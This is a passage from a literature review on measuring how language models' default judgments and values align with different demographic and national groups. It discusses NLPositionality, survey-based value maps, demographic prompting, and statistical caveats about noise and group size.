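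Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the situations where people use them and limiting any claim to the situation tested. Khan and colleagues likewise do not consider cultural evaluations "fundamentally invalid." The evidence supports statements such as "these models lean toward self-expression values" much better than it supports "this model is closest to Finland."

### Newer models

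Studies from 2026 find the same lean in newer models. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the map study with 12 models, mostly small open ones but also Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. With a neutral prompt, the other ten, including four Chinese models, all fell in the self-expression half. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) extended the findings of Tao and colleagues to five open models.

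Nguyen and Ahmad also measured how much each answer varied by chance and across 30 wordings of the prompt, then divided the sum of the two by the spread between models. This ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, meaning that the noise was larger than the differences between models. A friendly or combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units, more than the distance between many countries. However, the ratio compares models with each other, not with countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same Western answer, it would be high even though the lean was obvious. The high ratios show that researchers often can't tell which of two models is more Western, but they are weak evidence against the lean the models share.

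*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested models in a way closer to ordinary use, presenting ten personal dilemmas to Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini in seven languages. It scored the 840 responses for individualism and compared them with World Values Survey data from ten countries. All three models' responses were more individualist than the survey data on average, by 0.76 points, and the gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85. For Japan, the responses were more collectivist than the survey data, which suggests an outdated stereotype. Placing advice and survey answers on one scale takes some judgment, so the direction of these gaps is more reliable than their size.

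A model's country of origin is a poor guide to how well its answers match that country's respondents. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the Chinese model Qwen3-4B matched Chinese respondents worse than any other model matched any other country. The paper attributes this to safety training that suppresses culturally authentic answers, but the poor match alone doesn't show whether the cause is safety training or something else, such as the training text. The paper also reports that less than 15 minutes of extra training aimed at the five worst-matched profiles reduced another model's bias by 17 percent.

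### Whom demographic prompting helps

Demographic prompting might correct a model whose default answers favor some groups. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested it on 23 open models in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They applied the distance measure from OpinionQA to ratings of real texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, which came from a collection that Orlikowski and colleagues had assembled. When the prompt stated no group, the models were closest on average to White and college-educated annotators.

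Telling base models to answer as a member of a particular group improved their alignment with every group. In models trained to follow instructions, the kind people normally use, it improved alignment with White annotators and men but reduced it with Black annotators, Asian annotators and women. In judgments of offensiveness, telling these models to answer as a Black annotator lowered their alignment with Black annotators by 0.074. The drop for Black women was 0.087, the largest in the study.

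The models apparently exaggerated how much groups' offensiveness ratings differed from the average. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but stating that the annotator was Black raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet stating that the annotator was a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. For politeness, stating a group mostly improved alignment, because the models had rated emails as too impolite and nearly any stated group raised their ratings. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the same direction as the group's actual difference from the average.

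In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) found that two of three models exaggerated how much groups disagree. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. When real men and women judged hate speech, their majority votes agreed at 0.65. Llama 3.1's answers as a man and as a woman agreed at only 0.26, and Qwen 3's at only 0.14. Both models also showed less agreement than people did for the other four pairs of groups. The third model, Nemo, came close to the human figures for gender, race, religion and sexuality but greatly exaggerated disagreement between liberals and conservatives. Llama did better when Piot and Parapar asked it to answer as a member of one group predicting how another group would react.

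Adding more demographic detail to a prompt doesn't necessarily help. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the available attributes on five small models and five tasks. When prompting helped, one to three attributes usually worked best. For toxicity, four of the five models improved with a well-chosen combination, but for politeness four did best with no demographics. Selection explains some of the apparent advantage of short descriptions. Eight attributes give 28 possible pairs but only one full description, and the best of 28 tries will tend to beat a single try. Still, for toxicity the full description was significantly worse than the best one in most models.

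The most favorable result comes from much stronger models with an easier task. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result of a survey question and had them predict a particular group's answers. They correctly predicted the direction in which the group differed from the national result 79 to 83 percent of the time, counting "no difference" as half right. A simple statistical model managed 77 percent. Imam sells a competing system, which scored 84 percent, so he had little reason to favor Claude. But the gain in accuracy was small, since Claude misplaced about 6 percent of answers and the statistical model 7 percent. Starting from a real national figure may prevent the general upward shift that Occhipinti and colleagues saw, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

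### Surveys and NLPositionality compared

In NLPositionality, people judge whether a post is hate speech, which is the same task a moderation system performs. Opinion polls collect general views, such as whether greater respect for authority would be good, and a model that states tolerant views may still fail to recognize an insult. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether their results from multiple-choice questions carry over to conversation. NLPositionality can also assess datasets and detectors such as Perspective API, which can't answer poll questions.

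The scores also measure different things. NLPositionality's averages can hide a split within a group, but the OpinionQA measure reflects it. On the OpinionQA measure, a group divided evenly between "very bad" and "very good" has an alignment of only 0.5 with a group that unanimously says "okay." This measure also counts a constant difference in severity as disagreement, while Pearson's r ignores it. An r of 0.7 therefore can't be compared directly with an alignment of 0.7.

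Surveys have better samples than NLPositionality. Pew weights its answers to correct for over- or underrepresented groups, and Tao and colleagues used nationally representative data, whereas NLPositionality relied on whoever visited a website. Surveys are therefore a safer basis for statements about people over 65 or about Jordanians. But NLPositionality could choose items that match the tasks a system performs.

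Both methods show that a model's default answers fit some groups better than others, and that GPT-4 is relatively close to people in English-speaking countries. Both also find that several models align with educated people. Northern Europe is close to the GPT models on the values map but behind East Asia in most of NLPositionality's comparisons. These results are compatible because people can share a model's general values and still judge particular actions differently. The methods can't be compared on politics because NLPositionality didn't ask its volunteers about it.

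## How later studies used, extended and disputed the findings

Researchers who cite NLPositionality disagree on what it found. *Testing LLMs' Sensitivity to Sociodemographics in Offensive Speech Detection* (Draetta, Lo and colleagues) credits it with uncovering "a strong alignment" with WEIRD populations. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the finding that models' judgments of hate speech align best with those of Asian Americans.

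The WEIRD interpretation is based on the correlations for people from English-speaking countries, White and college-educated people, and people in their twenties. These range from 0.65 to 0.76 for Social Chemistry, Dynahate and GPT-4's judgments of actions, but only from 0.29 to 0.34 for Perspective API. Santy and colleagues wrote of "moderate correlations" and called language technologies WEIRD "to an extent." They did not ask participants about income, so they had no data on the "rich" in WEIRD.

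The interpretation about Asian Americans rests on GPT-4's hate speech results, where the correlation (r) is 0.39 for Asian Americans and 0.38 for White participants. GPT-4's highest correlation is with the group of Pacific Islanders and Native Australians, at 0.57, but that figure comes from only 27 annotations. Without that group, Asian Americans have the highest correlation for GPT-4 and HateRoBERTa, by 0.01 in both cases. Latino participants have the highest for Perspective API, and White participants have the highest for Rewire API.

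### Group size and noise

Both readings compare one group with another, while NLPositionality tests only whether each group's r differs from zero. Unequal group sizes make comparisons harder still, because averages over fewer annotators are noisier and tend to lower r. A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

r_observed = r_true × √(kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Here k is the number of annotators per item, ρ is the correlation between two members' ratings, and r_true is the correlation the group would have if an unlimited number of its members rated every item. Suppose r_true is 0.8 and ρ is 0.4.

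| Annotators per item (k) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed r | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

In NLPositionality, people from English-speaking countries gave 8,289 ratings of the 300 actions, about 28 per action, and their ratings correlate with Social Chemistry at r = 0.76. People from Latin America gave 281, about one per action if spread evenly, and theirs correlate at r = 0.45. In a calculation with invented values, two groups with identical opinions but these numbers of ratings would score 0.78 and 0.51, a gap nearly as large as the reported one.

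This is only an illustration, and it probably overstates the noise in the Latin American averages. The experiment drew about a third of each participant's items from those their demographic group had already rated, so the ratings were not evenly spread. The Latin American r of 0.45 also fails the paper's significance test, which would happen only if it covered about 80 actions or fewer. That implies at least three ratings per action, for which the formula gives 0.65 or more. But an r based on 80 actions has a margin of error of nearly 0.2 in either direction. Noise and chance together could explain much of the gap, though perhaps not all.

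Small groups get lower correlations on average, but the Baltic group is an exception. It supplied 140 ratings, half as many as the Latin American group, yet its correlation with Social Chemistry is 0.73. At 25 ratings each, 140 ratings could come from just six people, who could happen to share the dataset's judgments.

### Two reanalyses of the data

Alipour and colleagues tested the differences between groups directly. They combined NLPositionality's hate speech data with four other datasets, including POPQUORN and the one from *Annotators with Attitudes*, totaling 219,359 annotations. Three models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Solar 10.7B) labeled the same texts. The prompts repeated the wording the human annotators had seen, which avoided the mismatch in NLPositionality's GPT-4 prompt.

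Alipour and colleagues compared pairs of groups using Steiger's Z, which tests whether two correlations that share a variable differ. They also recomputed each difference on 1,000 random resamples of the annotations. The table gives the correlation (r) between GPT-4o mini's labels and each group's average.

| Dataset | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | – | 0.72 | – | 0.80 |
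| Measuring Hate Speech Corpus | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Only the gap between White and Black annotators was consistent across all five datasets. The models were slightly closer to Hispanic than to White annotators in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, but closer to White annotators in NLPositionality and the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus. They matched women's labels more closely than men's in four datasets and less closely in the fifth.

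Neither Steiger's Z nor the resampling removes the effect of group size. White annotators supplied 62 to 83 percent of the annotations in every dataset, and a smaller group's lower correlation would recur across resamples. A second analysis avoids the problem by predicting whether a model gives exactly the same label as an individual annotator. The odds of a match were about 7 percent lower for Black annotators than for White ones. Since the models matched about 60 percent of all annotations, that is a gap of roughly 2 percentage points, which is real but much smaller than the correlations of 0.41 and 0.66 would suggest.

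Demographics explained little of the variation between individuals. Alipour and colleagues report a pseudo-R², which measures how much a set of factors improves a prediction, with 0 meaning no improvement. It was 0.015 for gender, ethnicity and the choice of dataset together. It rose to 0.213 when they added four more factors:

- how evenly a text's annotators split;
- how severe an annotator was compared with others who rated the same text;
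- how closely the annotator agreed with the rest of their group;
- the label the annotator had given.

Some of this rise is close to automatic, because a model that gives one answer must disagree with half the annotators when they split evenly over a post. The racial gap grew when the extra factors were included. The odds of a match went from 7 percent lower for Black annotators to about 11 percent lower.

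In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) came to the more reassuring conclusion that the under-representation of particular groups is "not a substantial concern" when models label data. They had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each label NLPositionality's hate speech posts, texts from POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness tasks, and a set of Wikipedia comments, using three different prompts for every text.

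Disagreement among the human annotators was the best predictor of whether a model matched an annotator. The models agreed slightly less with White annotators than with others on NLPositionality's posts, and slightly more on POPQUORN. The researchers estimated that the models were at most about 5 percent more likely to agree with one group than with another.

Both papers found similarly small differences at the individual level. Their results still point in opposite directions for White annotators on the same posts, perhaps partly because a group's correlation and its members' agreement are different measures.

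Suppose a model flags five of ten posts as hateful. In Group A, 40 percent of members flag each of those five posts and nobody flags the rest. The group's average correlates perfectly with the model's labels, so r is 1, but members match the model on an average of 70 percent of posts. In Group B, everyone flags four of the model's five posts and one other. Its r is 0.6, but every member matches the model on 80 percent of posts. NLPositionality's measure would rank Group A closer to the model, and Brown and colleagues' measure would rank Group B closer.

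The wording of the prompts could add to this. Brown and colleagues asked the models whether posts were "toxic," but the volunteers had judged whether posts were hate speech, a narrower category. A model answering the broader question will probably flag more posts, and so agree more often with annotators who flag many.

The two teams also coded race differently. Brown and colleagues grouped annotators as White or non-White, which put Black and Asian annotators together. On these same posts, GPT-4o mini's correlation (r) was 0.65 with Asian annotators and 0.41 with Black annotators, so merging the two groups could hide the one gap that Alipour and colleagues found everywhere.

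A bigger problem is how Brown and colleagues treated people outside the United States, whom NLPositionality never asked about ethnicity. They don't explain how they coded these people, but they count 296 White annotators, 766 non-White annotators and only 19 with no answer. In the original hate speech data, White participants supplied 59 percent of the annotations with a known ethnicity. If the proportion of people was similar, only about 200 of the 766 had reported a non-White ethnicity. The other 560 or so would have no recorded ethnicity and would include White people in Britain or Canada. In that case, the result compares White Americans with everyone else and doesn't contradict a gap between White and Black Americans.

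The education result is also hard to interpret. In the text, Brown and colleagues describe 253 of NLPositionality's annotators as college-educated and 614 as not. Their summary table appears to reverse these numbers, and the table's version fits the original participants better. They also count 1,082 annotators for a task that originally had 484. NLPositionality was designed to keep collecting data, so they may have used a later version of the dataset, but they don't explain the difference.

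### Related results from POPQUORN

Other teams also tested whether models match some demographic groups better than others, but without using NLPositionality's data. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared nine models' ratings with those of POPQUORN's annotators. For both offensiveness and politeness, the models' ratings were closer to White annotators' ratings than to Black or Asian annotators'. Most models were also closer to women's ratings than to men's on politeness, but only one showed a significant gender difference on offensiveness.

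Sun and colleagues measured the models' distance from each group's average rating, so the noise in small groups' averages affects their results too. This noise would make the models look further from Black and Asian annotators even if all groups had the same views.

Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, used a better design for this purpose, comparing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with individual POPQUORN annotators. Their statistical model accounted for differences between texts and for annotators who habitually rated severely. On a five-point scale, the models were about 0.2 points further from Black annotators than from White ones on offensiveness, and about 0.15 points further on politeness. The models' distance from annotators did not differ significantly between White and Asian annotators or between men and women.

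Schäfer and colleagues still found a gap for Black annotators when they did not average over groups, but they found none for Asian annotators. They kept only three annotations per text, so they may have missed a small one. They stress that all the effects are small and that demographics account for little of the distance between people and models.

They also found that the gap between models and annotators on offensiveness grew by about 0.01 points per year of the annotator's age. Over 40 years that adds up to 0.4 points, twice the racial gap. This result fits NLPositionality's finding about younger people better than that paper's own age figures do, because those figures do not fall steadily with age.

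A 2024 study of GPT-4's safety judgments by Movva and colleagues has been received much like NLPositionality. Schäfer and colleagues cite it as evidence of significant demographic disparities, while Alipour and colleagues cite it for the point that statistically significant correlations do not guarantee a consistent difference between groups.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 tests by Occhipinti and colleagues point the same way on race.

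### Later work on norms and positionality

The study closest in subject to NLPositionality appears to have overlooked it. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 400 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry and asked what share of people would agree with each. They compared the answers with those of 100 of the dataset's original annotators, all in the United States. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had analyzed how language models align with particular demographic groups on social and moral norms. NLPositionality had done this for GPT-4 and Delphi two years earlier, using actions from the same dataset, but the 2025 paper's reference list does not include it.

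Galarnyk and colleagues measured the distance, on a five-point scale, between a model's answer and a group's most common answer. Nine of the eleven models were closest to people aged 18 to 29 and the other two to people in their thirties, which agrees with NLPositionality's result on age. They also report a lean toward wealthier people. Eight models were closest to those earning $75,000 to $100,000, but the other three, including GPT-4o, were closest to those earning under $30,000.

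These rankings are fragile because the annotators agreed with each other only at about chance level (Krippendorff's alpha was -0.032). With so little agreement, a group's most common answer may depend heavily on which of its members took part. The overlap with NLPositionality on age is suggestive, but it is only weak evidence of replication.

Santy and colleagues had conceded that demographics are a crude stand-in for a person's perspective. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limit. In the study, 30 crowd workers judged the fairness of short texts, marked which parts of their identity or background had felt relevant, highlighted the words that had influenced them and wrote a brief explanation. The relevant parts of a person's identity changed from one text to the next, which a fixed demographic label cannot record. Some workers expressed doubt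 about their own judgment or changed their view. But the method takes more time and effort, and it can lead workers to disclose painful experiences.

*Label from Somewhere*, by Arzberger and colleagues, shares NLPositionality's vocabulary but does not build on that study. It cites Cambo and Gergle's 2022 paper, which introduced model positionality, and Alipour and colleagues, but not NLPositionality. Arzberger and colleagues ask annotators to examine their own position, as social researchers do, while Santy and colleagues infer positionality from patterns in the labels.

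*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "positionality" to summaries, which NLPositionality's method does not handle well. The researchers had three small open models summarize 154 interviews in which Black and White Americans described their lives. They then measured how each summary's wording, emotional tone and themes differed from those of the interview, and called the resulting profile of a model its "positionality portrait."

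When the prompt stated the speaker's race and gender, all three models became less likely to identify self-awareness or personal growth as a theme in Black men's stories. Three psychology researchers read eight of the interviews and found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black people's stories. They found gender stereotypes more often in summaries of men's stories than of women's. Eight interviews are too few to establish how common such stereotypes are. The paper's related work discussion covers Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues but not NLPositionality.

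Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, cite NLPositionality as earlier work but develop a theory instead of using its method. They argue that "bias" implies deviation from a standard, such as anti-discrimination law for a hiring system, and that no such standard exists for a model's advice or fiction. "Positionality" avoids the implication that a model could have no position. They do not claim that models have lived experience or can be accountable speakers.

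In their account, a model's position builds up in layers, from the training text and later tuning to the system prompt, the application and the conversation. They also distinguish between the positions of a model's creators, the behaviour those creators intend and the behaviour the model actually shows. NLPositionality's correlations describe only the model's actual behaviour under one prompt. GPT-4's correlations on hate speech were low, for example, but a prompt that asked about rude language could have changed its apparent position without any change to the model.
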